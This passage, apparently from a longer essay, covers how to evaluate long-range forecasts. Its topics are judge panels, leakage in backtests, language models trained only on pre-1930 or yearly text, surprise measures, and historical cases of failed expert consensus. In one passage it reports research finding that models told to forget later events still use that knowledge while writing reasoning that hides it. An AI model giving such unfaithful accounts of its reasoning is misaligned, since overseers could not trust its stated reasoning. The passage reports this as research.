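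Judges shouldn't know what the forecasters predicted. This is easy to arrange if a forecast was kept sealed, but not if newspapers have quoted it for years. For well-known forecasts, organisers could ask judges which ones they remember, then compare the verdicts of judges who remember some with those of judges who remember none. To check whether hindsight affects how judges score old predictions, organisers could mix in invented predictions that are equally vague and count how many the judges mark as right.

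Training may also make judges more consistent. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, a study of how people evaluate intelligence reports, argues that training can substantially improve agreement between evaluators. But training could teach all the judges to make the same mistake.

Organisers can estimate the error rate by including questions with known answers, but they need many. Bosse and colleagues used 100 questions and got an interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. If a panel with an error rate in that range judges events of a certain kind true 82% of the time, the corrected figure could be from 83% to 90%. The test questions should also be as hard to judge as the real ones.

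Organisers should publish each judge's vote and reasons as well as the verdict. A vote of 6 to 5 and a vote of 11 to 0 both resolve a question as "yes", but a bad score after the close vote is weak evidence against a forecaster. If the votes split along a known dispute, readers can recalculate the scores using each side's judges separately. A forecaster who ranks first with either set of judges has a stronger claim to skill than one whose rank depends on who was on the panel.

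## Backtests with models trained on old text

A panel that meets in 2031 still has to guess what will happen by 2040, but a backtest covers a period that is already over. If a forecaster with only the information available in 1930 gave the chance of some event by 1955, anyone could score the forecast today. But people now alive know how the twentieth century went, and language models trained on their writing can reproduce that knowledge. Leakage is information from after the forecast date that reaches the model being tested. It can make the model appear to forecast an outcome that it is actually recalling.

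### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy is to tell a current model to use only what people knew on a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, with nine models and 477 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 of the questions resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest resolved after the latest. The models were told to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If they could do so, they should have been about equally accurate on both groups.

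The models were more accurate on the older group. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, possibly because elections and wars receive so much coverage. This is a problem for long-range backtests, because most of their questions would be about prominent events.

To check whether the later questions were just harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which came after GPT-5.1's training data ended but before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better). On questions too recent for either model, DeepSeek did slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. This is only one pair of models, but difficulty can't explain why DeepSeek did better on the questions whose answers it could have seen.

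Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. When the models reasoned step by step under the instruction, more than 98% of their reasoning did not refer to later events, yet the gap remained. It was larger for models with special training in reasoning (0.097) than for the others (0.067). Li and colleagues suggest that such training teaches models to write acceptable arguments for answers they already have, though the reasoning models may also remember more.

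A model told to ignore everything after a certain date may be unable to do so, even if nothing in its training works against the instruction, because much of the text it learned from carries no clear date. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for the first published figure for US economic growth in each quarter and told it to ignore all later information. They then compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise, the difference between actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected. If the model were using no later information, its errors should be unrelated to that surprise. But for every percentage point by which the next quarter's growth beat expectations, the model's estimate for the current quarter was about 0.16 points higher. This result covers 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, and appears only after adjusting for current and past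 growth and for the professionals' forecasts. Crane and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

They also had the model pretend to be a forecaster on past dates, and it did about as well as the professionals, often somewhat better. But it was only modestly more accurate when it could use everything it remembered, including the outcomes. From the first comparison alone, someone might have concluded that the model was an excellent forecaster.

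### Leaks from outside the model

A search engine can also leak the future. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split models' written reasoning into single claims, checked when each claim became public, and estimated how much each one moved the forecast. Their leakage rate is

(total influence of claims from after the forecast date) / (total influence of all claims).

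On 1,942 questions whose answers the models could have learned in training, the leak rate under a date instruction was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Giving the models a search tool limited to earlier dates raised the rates to 13.1% and 4.7%, respectively. Another 827 questions resolved after the training data of all three tested models ended, so any leaks on them must have come from the search results. The leak rate on these questions with search was between 16.7% and 18.5%.

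Checking every claim and searching again when one failed reduced the leakage rate on the older questions to 1.8% or less. But this method examines only what a model writes. In Li and colleagues' study, leaked knowledge improved forecasts even when the written reasoning showed no sign of it, so a low leakage rate is weak evidence that a forecast is free of such knowledge.

Paleka and colleagues show why date filters fail. Some pages carry the wrong date, and others change after publication. Even when the dates are correct, the way a modern search engine ranks the pages can reveal later events. When they searched for "wuhan" and excluded everything after late 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous worldwide only with Covid. They recommend older search methods or a fixed archive, though both may find less useful material.

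A model may know about events after the training cutoff its developer states. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told the model that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Biden and Xi on 15 November, although it could have guessed. A model's release date is a safer limit on what it could have learned in training.

Finally, the choice of questions can leak the answers. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the year of the test can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not be known yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark, and at least 10% in another, could be answered without forecasting for reasons like this.

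### Models that never saw the future

In a talk called *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposed training models only on text from before a chosen date, such as 2019, 1900 or 200 AD, so that they couldn't have memorized later events. A model whose training text stopped at 2019 could forecast the years up to 2024. Evans was more interested in how well it would forecast the next six months once it was given early evidence of a pandemic, which people found very hard, than in whether it would predict the pandemic itself.

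Researchers have since built several such models. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained Talkie, the largest described here, on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They used text only through the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to that date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained almost entirely on books from Harvard's library. It also mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models built by economic historians, with training text that ends at a different date for each model.

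Financial researchers have built series with one model per year to test trading signals on past data. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents ChronoGPT-Instruct, and *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents twelve models from another series. In the table, tokens are words or parts of words.

| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Tokens of text | Years from end date to 2026 |
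|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 113 |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion | 80 to 113 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 96 |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | 1999 to 2024 | roughly 1.8 billion | 70 billion | 2 to 27 |
| DatedGPT | 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 billion | 100 billion per model | 2 to 13 |

The last column gives the longest horizon that researchers can score today. A DatedGPT model with a 2013 text cutoff could answer questions with a 13-year horizon, almost as long as the wait from 2026 to 2040, and a ChronoGPT model with a 1999 cutoff could answer 25-year ones.

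Evans also considers a cheaper design, which trains one model on text from all periods, labels every document with its date, and asks for answers as of a given year, though he expects some contamination. In *A Model of the Language Process*, Duderstadt and Helm (2026) trained a small model on American English from 1990 to 2019 with year labels, starting from a model that had none. The labels alone did not keep the periods apart. Given the sentence "President ___ made a speech today" and a year, the model favoured Obama whatever the year, and it gave sensible answers only after a statistical correction.

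### Measuring surprise

So far, researchers have mainly tested the historical models by measuring how much later events surprise them. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually follow gives the probability of the whole text. The surprise, in bits per byte, is

−ln(probability of the text) / (ln 2 × length of the text in bytes).

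Dividing by ln 2 converts the logarithm to bits, where one bit corresponds to halving the probability. Dividing by the length makes long and short descriptions comparable. In plain English text, one byte is usually one character.

Levine and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 5,000 descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Talkie's average surprise rises for events after 1930, most sharply in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. TypewriterLM's surprise averages 1.235 bits per byte for events before its end date and 1.604 for those after it, while Talkie's rises from 1.138 to 1.605. Llama 3.1, a modern model, shows no such rise in the twentieth century, so the later events are not simply harder to describe.

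The results suggest that the end dates mostly hold. It's tempting to read Talkie's curve as a measure of foresight as well, with the future still partly visible in the 1930s and lost by the 1970s. But roughly speaking,

probability of the description = probability of the event × probability of those exact words, given the event.

Someone in 1930 might have been certain that people would put a satellite into orbit by 1960, but could not have expected the word "Sputnik". A description of a new war between France and Germany, however, needs only familiar words, so it may cause little surprise even if the model gave such a war a low chance.

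The wording of a description affects the surprise far more than the event itself does. If the model gives an event a 1% chance instead of 50%, the surprise of a 100-byte description rises by log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits, or 0.056 bits per byte. Talkie's surprise rises by an average of 0.467 bits per byte at its end date, more than eight times as much. Most of that rise must come from words, names and topics that were new to the model, or from details it could not have predicted.

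TypewriterLM's figures support this. Luo and colleagues trained one version further on about a thousand question-and-answer examples, and its average surprise for events before 1913 rose from 1.235 to 1.958. That is about twice the rise that the original version shows at its end date. The extra training had mainly changed the kind of text the model predicted. It hadn't made the model forget history, since this version recalled more of those events when asked.

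Leakage may also have affected the shape of Talkie's curve. The model learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, which would lower its surprise in the 1940s and make the rise in the 1950s look steeper.

### A test that would measure forecasting

Wording matters less if researchers compare a model's probabilities for two descriptions that differ only in the outcome. In 1930 the United States still banned the sale of alcohol, and many people wondered whether the ban would last. It ended in December 1933. Researchers could give a model trained on text up to 1930 the words "In 1935 the sale of liquor in the United States was" and compare the probabilities of "lawful" and "unlawful" as the next word. If these are 6% and 2%, the implied chance of repeal by 1935 is 6/(6 + 2) = 75%.

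But "lawful" may just be the commoner word. Suppose that in sentences unrelated to alcohol the model gives "lawful" 9% and "unlawful" 1%. Dividing by these figures gives

(6/9) / (6/9 + 2/1) = 25%.

The forecast would earn a Brier score of 0.06 without the correction and 0.56 with it, so whether the model looks very good or poor depends on the correction. Duderstadt and Helm solve a similar problem by giving all plausible words the same starting probability, then measuring how strongly each completed sentence points to a particular year. Their method needs a model that has learned to date text, and the model can't date text to years after its training ends. For a forecast, researchers would have to check whether the answer stays similar across several neutral sentences and wordings.

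Questions should also be written in the style of the model's period. Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite 2,048 multiple-choice items about everyday activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, Talkie's barely changed, and that of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Modern phrasing can therefore hide some of an old model's ability. Forecasters of the time rarely gave probabilities, so asking an old model for a percentage, though simpler, may work poorly because it has had few examples to learn from.

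Choosing which events to ask about is harder than wording the questions. Someone in 2026 who asks a model trained on text up to 1930 about uranium bombs reveals that the subject matters. Paleka and colleagues point out that news reports favour things that happened, and that closed companies disappear from the news, so nobody thinks to ask about their later revenue. Researchers could avoid much of this bias by taking questions from sources of the time, such as newspaper editorials, election bets and parliamentary debates, and keeping those about events that never happened. Some questions should cover cases where the experts of the day were wrong, to catch models that only repeat the newspapers they were trained on.

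Levine and colleagues list better measures of forecasting as future work, including how performance declines at longer horizons. Luo and colleagues also leave such tests to future research.

### When leaked data make forecasts worse

The yearly models have already been tested against real outcomes, though only over very short horizons. Yan and colleagues had their DatedGPT models rate 61,290 sets of company headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price, with each set rated by the model whose training text ended the year before. A rating one standard deviation more positive was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, including those from years covered by its training text, the figure rose to 0.330. The differences between its ratings and those of the earlier models also predicted returns, which suggests that it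 had learned something about the outcomes.

*Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (September 2026) found nearly the opposite. Chen, Chen and colleagues used models that forecast series of numbers instead of reading text. They gave each model the same past returns and varied only the year its training data ended. Among models trained on US shares, those that had seen data from after the forecast date were less accurate in 18 of 20 comparisons for the US market. The median advantage of the models that had not seen later data was 5.9% of the error made by predicting the historical average.

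Adding the last year of data before the forecast date lowered the average error by 0.72 points on the same scale, but adding the following year raised it by 5.65 points. Each model was trained from scratch, so part of the difference may come from training them separately. When the training data covered shares from around the world, the median effect of later data on US forecasts was a small improvement of 1.4 points.

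As with departures from the consensus, later data improve a forecast only if they move it in the right direction and by less than twice its original error. A model trained on news of a company's bankruptcy can correct its forecast for that company exactly, but one that has learned how share prices generally behaved in 2015 may apply that pattern to 2010, where it doesn't fit. This could explain why the two studies disagree, though they also differ in their tasks and methods.

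Chen and colleagues conclude that training on later data breaks the rules of a backtest but doesn't prove that the score was inflated. Researchers therefore can't correct a contaminated test by subtracting a standard amount from the score, and a poor score doesn't show that the model hadn't seen later data. Li and colleagues' results suggest that leakage will usually raise scores on questions about famous events, where the training text states the answer.

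### What old models still get wrong

Training only on old text does not remove leakage completely. When asked who was president in 1936, Talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt, who was elected two years after its text was supposed to end, and listed several of his laws. Such facts can enter through misdated documents or introductions and footnotes that later editors added to old books. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to series that the library had catalogued under the year they began. One, on American mineral resources, began in 1882, but a later volume described the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. The other, a journal of the House of Representatives, began in 1789 and later covered the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

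To look for leaks, Luo and colleagues asked the models about 1,744 events. For events after the end date, even the leakiest model gave correct details in only 0.9% of its answers. But this test can miss leaks, because a model that can't repeat most of what it has read will also fail to repeat most of what leaked. Under a stricter standard that also required the right year, the chat version of Talkie recalled 34.5% of the events before its end date, and the best version of TypewriterLM recalled only 6.2%. Leaked text may still affect a model's forecasts even if the model can't repeat it.

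The test by He and colleagues has the same weakness. None of their models named a president elected after its training text ended. But the 2016 model also gave George W. Bush as the winner of the 2008 election, which took place well before its training text ended.

When developers use modern models to teach a model trained on old text to converse, they can introduce modern material into it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded Talkie's answers during this training, and Claude Opus 4.6 held practice conversations with it. After the training, an earlier version answered in numbered lists like those on modern websites. Luo and colleagues limit the problem by accepting a training answer only if its words, apart from some common function words, appear in an old source document, although Claude helped write the questions. A test based on the probabilities a model assigns to sentences can avoid conversational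 training by using the base version.

Scanning errors make much of the old text less useful for training. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, models trained on text from ordinary scanning software achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to about 70%. Newer software makes fewer mistakes, but it relies on modern AI and sometimes inserts modern facts.

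The resulting models are weak. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense where guessing gives 25%, Talkie scored 49.8% and TypewriterLM 36.1%. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth of Talkie's parameters, scored 48.8%. Levine and colleagues also trained a copy of Talkie on modern web pages. The copy did better than the original on average, but leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Much of the remaining gap may come from poor scans and the subjects that old books cover.

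Backtests also provide few independent tests, because only three separate 25-year periods fit between 1930 and 2026. Hundreds of questions about 1955 would all depend on the Depression and the Second World War. Models with other end dates add less independent evidence than they seem to, because forecasts from 1913 and 1930 would both depend on the same war. Even a perfectly dated collection of text is not a fair sample of what people knew, since later generations chose which books to keep. Evans calls this the "shadow of the future" on past data.

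### From a small 1930 model to a frontier model

Even if Talkie were well calibrated over 25 years, that would not be a reason to accept a 2026 model's 7% probability that respiratory infections will be halved. The two models differ in size, training text and later training, and today's systems also search the web. A bad result for Talkie would not show that a 2026 model forecasts badly either, because Talkie might fail at questions that a stronger model could handle.

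Comparisons between old models may carry over better. Levine and colleagues plan to train larger versions, which would show how accuracy at each horizon changes with size. Researchers would still have to be careful about extending that trend to frontier models, because greater capability might help at short range but hurt at long range, as in the Freeciv games. The old models may all be too small to show this pattern.

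Models trained on old text could also test other ways of judging forecasters before their questions resolve. Researchers could train many models on text up to 1930, measure how consistent their forecasts are or how closely they agree with each other, and see which measure best picks out the models that were right about 1955. Researchers can't yet run this test on current models' forecasts for 2040. But the test needs models that forecast well enough to differ in skill, and agreement among models that all learned from Harvard's library may be weak evidence that they are right.

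The most direct evidence would come from a frontier model whose training text stops at an early date. Evans estimated that training a leading model cost more than $200 million and might require 50 trillion words, far more than survive from 1930. He suggests that a developer could avoid most of the extra cost by training on text in chronological order and saving a copy of the model at, say, the end of 2021 before continuing. The copy might be slightly worse than a normal model, but researchers could already score its five-year forecasts for 2026. They could not score its fourteen-year forecasts until 2035.

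## Historical cases in which the experts were wrong

A model trained on text up to 1930 could do well on many questions about 1955 by repeating predictions from 1930 newspapers. Where those predictions were right, it would score the same as a model that had worked out the answer independently. Only cases in which the consensus was wrong can distinguish the two models, so researchers would like to test forecasters on a collection of such cases.

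### How to choose the cases

A test built from a list of famous surprises would reward the wrong forecaster. Suppose experts give each of 100 events a 90% chance and are well calibrated, so ten of the events don't happen. One rival gives every event a 10% chance. Another, who has real insight, gives 60% to 20 events she considers doubtful, eight of which don't happen, and 97.5% to the other 80, two of which don't happen. The table gives the average Brier scores.

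| Forecaster | Ten failures only | All 100 events |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Experts (always 90%) | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Forecaster with insight | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The forecaster who knows nothing easily wins on the ten events the experts got wrong, but comes last across all 100 events, where the forecaster with insight comes first. But her lead over the experts is small, and it would take about 150 independent cases for that lead to reach twice its standard error.

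*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a worthwhile strategy. Selecting cases this way also makes good forecasters look timid because, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains, extreme events will seem to have been worse than forecast even if the forecasts were calibrated. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2026 that still evaluated only the forecasts issued when an extreme event occurred.

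Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting a very unlikely event can be a sign of poor judgement. Suppose that 80 forecasters weigh all the evidence and 20 follow hunches. Each careful forecaster has a 5% chance of predicting some unlikely event, and each hunch-follower has a 40% chance. If the event happens, about four careful forecasters and eight hunch-followers will have predicted it. Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives a real example from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. One economist correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low, but he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters in the two previous periods.

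Researchers should choose cases by what people believed beforehand. They could take every event that had a probability below 10% in a survey or market on a certain date, including the many that never happened.

A forecaster could beat the experts without knowing which of their predictions would fail. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), an article about Tetlock's earlier 20-year study of expert predictions, reports that more than a quarter of the events experts called a sure thing did not happen. If exactly a quarter fail, experts who say 100% get an average Brier score of 0.25, while someone who changes every 100% to 75% gets 0.19 (lower is better). A test of AI forecasters should include this correction as a baseline, since it requires no insight into any particular case.

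### Trends that reversed

A consensus often fails because experts extend a trend that is about to break. Merrill and colleagues had found that more capable models did worse at long range in the Freeciv games and artificial epidemics, and they looked for the same pattern in real data. They showed models the numbers without saying what the numbers measured, so the models had no published opinion to copy. The table gives the correlation between capability and accuracy, measured by CRPS. A negative figure means more capable models did worse.

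| Series | Forecast range | Correlation (95% interval) | Chosen for a reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices in 19 US cities, up to December 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 (−0.82 to −0.40) | Yes |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12–48 months | −0.59 (−0.82 to −0.25) | Yes |
| Daily COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30–210 days | −0.54 (−0.78 to −0.19) | Yes |
| Measles cases in US states, 1,339 seasons | 20 weeks | −0.41 (−0.69 to −0.03) | No |

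The series chosen for their reversals have the same weakness as the ten failures, because a model that always forecast a collapse would have done well on them. House prices kept rising quickly for three years after December 2002, so if the series had stopped then, forecasts of strong growth might have been the best ones. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that these three sets cannot show how often models would fail in this way in real use.

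The measles data are a fairer test because nobody picked the seasons for being unusual. They cover 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, and the researchers left out only seasons with too little data or very few cases. Every epidemic did eventually peak, as measles epidemics do. More capable models did better at forecasting two weeks ahead, with a correlation of +0.64. The correlation fell to zero at about eight weeks ahead and was negative from twelve.

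The negative result depends partly on which models took part. Without the three Mistral models, the correlation at 16 weeks shrinks from −0.40 to −0.20, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Most of the models' forecasts were also too low. At 16 weeks, only 21% of outcomes fell below the average model's highest number, when 90% should have. As in Freeciv, the more capable models came closer to 90%, but they also made some enormous overestimates.

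Two sets of influenza data showed no such pattern, with correlations of +0.14 and +0.22 that could both be due to chance. Merrill and colleagues had settled on accelerating growth as the trigger before testing either disease, and flu epidemics overshoot much less than the worst measles outbreaks. The result supports their explanation, although the older flu data covered only seven models.

### What changed when models knew the subject

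A warning that the trend might not continue made little difference for COVID-19 or hyperinflation. Naming the subject raised the correlation between model capability and performance for COVID-19 and house prices but did not change it for hyperinflation. When the prompt gave the country and starting date of a COVID-19 series, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39, so the more capable models now did better. For house prices it rose by 0.86, enough to turn positive.

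The improvements may come from memory rather than better forecasting. A model that recognises the American housing boom can retrieve how it ended from its training data, and more capable models probably retain more of this information. The measles test mostly avoids this problem, because the researchers added only a sentence saying that the numbers described a communicable disease. With that sentence, the correlation shrank from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks but only from −0.49 to −0.39 at 12 weeks, so general knowledge of epidemics seems to have helped somewhat.

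In the hyperinflation test, the models had the relevant knowledge but did not use it well. Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening to the economy in each of the 12 episodes, and the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. Both misses were for Indonesia in 1993–97, where the crisis began after the data shown to the models ended.

Claude Opus 4.6's median forecast for prices in Brazil, from a series covering 1985–1989, was about seven million times higher than the outcome. The model wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, making lower values possible. It then continued, "But following the trend...", and gave its median forecast. An error this large can result from overestimating the monthly growth factor by 39% for 48 months, because the errors compound.

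The researchers picked this single response as an illustration. Still, someone grading the written reasoning might have credited the model for considering the main alternative, even though that alternative barely affected its number. A grader should therefore also check whether the forecast gives each scenario a sensible weight.

### Betting against the market

A model cannot remember the outcomes of events that happened after its training data ends, and market prices record what people believed before those events. *TimeSeek* used 150 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved after October 2025, and did not show the models the price. Claude Opus 4.5's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points in 303 cases. These cases are selected using only the forecasts and prices, so they avoid the selection trap.

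When the market price was between 40% and 60%, the outcome fell on Claude's side 80.9% of the time. When the price was below 10% or above 90%, it did so in only 16 of 81 cases (19.8%). Claude was usually wrong when it rejected a strong consensus, but it was right about twice as often as expected if the market were calibrated, because a calibrated market would be wrong in fewer than 10% of such cases.

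Claude's forecasts in these cases were nevertheless much less accurate than the market's, probably because they moved too far from the price. Suppose the price is 5%, Claude says 60%, and such events happen 20% of the time. The market's expected Brier score is 0.18 and Claude's is 0.32, while a forecast of 20% would score 0.16.

The evidence for this is weak, however. *TimeSeek* gives no confidence intervals and counts each market up to five times, at different dates, so the 16 successes could come from as few as four markets. The models also searched the web with a date filter, which may have let some later information through.

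Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) measured what betting on disagreements between AI forecasts and market prices would earn in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* For the two most accurate models, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, bets made when the forecast was 70 to 90 points from the price won only 10.5% of the time but returned almost 200%. A contract bought for 3 cents pays a dollar if the event happens, so a few wins can cover many losses. For seven weaker models, bets at the same distance won 7% of the time and lost more than half the money.

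Large disagreements made up only about 1% of the two best models' bets, so a handful of events decided the result. A profit also doesn't prove that a forecast was accurate. If the price is 50%, the true chance is 60% and a model says 90%, buying the contract makes money on average even though the market's forecast is closer to the truth. (One of the researchers works for Kalshi, which has an interest in showing that traders can profit.)

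One of the team's live trades is an example of well-founded dissent from the market. In March 2026 the US government announced that it would release 172 million barrels from its emergency oil reserve. Kalshi had a contract on whether the reserve would still be above 415 million barrels in the official figure for 1 April. A trading agent based on Gemini 3 first rated this unlikely, as the market did. It then found that the official count took place at 7 a.m. on Fridays and that the government had awarded the first contracts only on Friday 27 March, so the next figure would not include the release. The agent bought at 12 cents, and the next day's report gave the reserve as 415.44 million barrels.

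The evidence was public, and other traders had apparently overlooked or underweighted it. But the agent beat the consensus by reading the rules of a statistic carefully, and it only had to be right about the next day. Questions about 2040 rarely depend on such a detail.

Access to current evidence can also stop a model from following a trend. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a question on whether South Korea's central bank would keep its interest rate unchanged in July 2026, as it had many times before. Models without search tools gave this a 60–83% chance. With search, they found a split vote on the bank's committee and signs of rising inflation, and gave it at most 30%. The bank raised the rate. Across the benchmark, search corrected 41 badly forecast questions and spoiled 11 others. Economists may well have expected the rise by then, so the example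 shows a broken trend but not necessarily a mistaken consensus.

Scientific breakthroughs might provide further cases. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) used five language models to measure how predictable the text of more than two million papers was. The models' training had ended before the papers were published. Papers that later appeared on lists of the year's breakthroughs had less predictable text. As with the measurements of Talkie on later events, this may reflect a paper's wording more than its result.

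### Asking a model from 1930 about war

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie, a model trained on text up to 1930, did not predict a second world war, on the grounds that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Its output also included warnings of old hatreds in Europe and of possible conflict between China and Japan, or between Italy and Yugoslavia.

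This anecdote cannot count as a score. Talkie gave no probability, and a generous judge could treat its warning about China and Japan as a success, since Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. Its answer also may not represent informed opinion in 1930. When asked about 2026, Talkie described steamships taking ten days between London and New York, although the fastest liners of 1930 crossed the Atlantic in about five, so it may have been repeating much older books.

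A proper test would have a model estimate the chance of war between many pairs of countries, including pairs that never fought. A model that predicted war between every pair would then lose most of its score.

### Three candidate cases

The training data of modern models includes how the famous failures ended, so researchers need either a model trained only on older text or a way to disguise the events. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the names in real news stories and shifts all the dates by the same amount before asking what happens next. This could work for obscure events, but a model would probably still recognise the collapse of the Soviet Union. For any case, researchers should establish what the consensus was and whether the evidence against it had already been published.

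**The Soviet collapse.** In the mid-1980s most Western specialists expected the Soviet Union to stagnate or reform slowly, and few expected it to disappear within a decade. Yet in a 1970 essay the dissident Andrei Amalrik had asked whether the country would survive until 1984, though he expected a war with China to bring it down. In 1976 the French demographer Emmanuel Todd argued from rising infant mortality that the system was decaying. The outcome also depended heavily on decisions that Mikhail Gorbachev had not yet made in 1980, so even an excellent forecaster that year might have given a collapse by 1991 only a 10% chance.

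Researchers could avoid selection bias by asking about every communist government that existed in 1985. Someone who predicted that all of them would fall would have been right about the Soviet Union and most of eastern Europe, but wrong about China, Vietnam, Laos, Cuba and North Korea. The eastern European governments fell in quick succession, partly because Moscow stopped protecting them, so they would not be independent cases.

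**The Simon–Ehrlich wager.** In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would become cheaper, after inflation, over the next ten years. Ehrlich expected population growth to make them scarce. He lost, and paid Simon $576.07 in 1990. Economists had published evidence before the bet that the cost of extracting most minerals had fallen for nearly a century. But this is a poor example of a failed consensus, because many economists already agreed with Simon. It is also a single result, and Ehrlich would have won the same bet from 2000 to 2010, when all five metals became more expensive. A better test would use many commodities and starting dates.

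**The 2008 financial crisis.** Most economists and central bankers did not foresee a banking collapse. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, told Congress that the damage from risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained. But by 2005 the economist Robert Shiller had published data showing how far American house prices had risen above their historical level. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, had warned the same year that new financial products could make a crisis worse. The public knew much less about how heavily particular banks and insurers were exposed to mortgages. A forecaster could have found good reasons to expect house prices to fall, but would have found it harder to predict which institutions would fail.

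These should be separate questions, and researchers should ask the one about house prices for other countries too. Prices later fell sharply in Ireland and Spain, which had also had housing booms, but Australia and Canada had no comparable crash. This is the easiest of the three cases to test now because the ChronoGPT series already includes a model whose training text ends in 2005. None of the models described earlier has an end date suited to forecasting the Soviet collapse. The 2005 model may be too small to forecast well, but researchers could at least check whether it gives a higher probability of a crash for the countries that had one than for those that did not.
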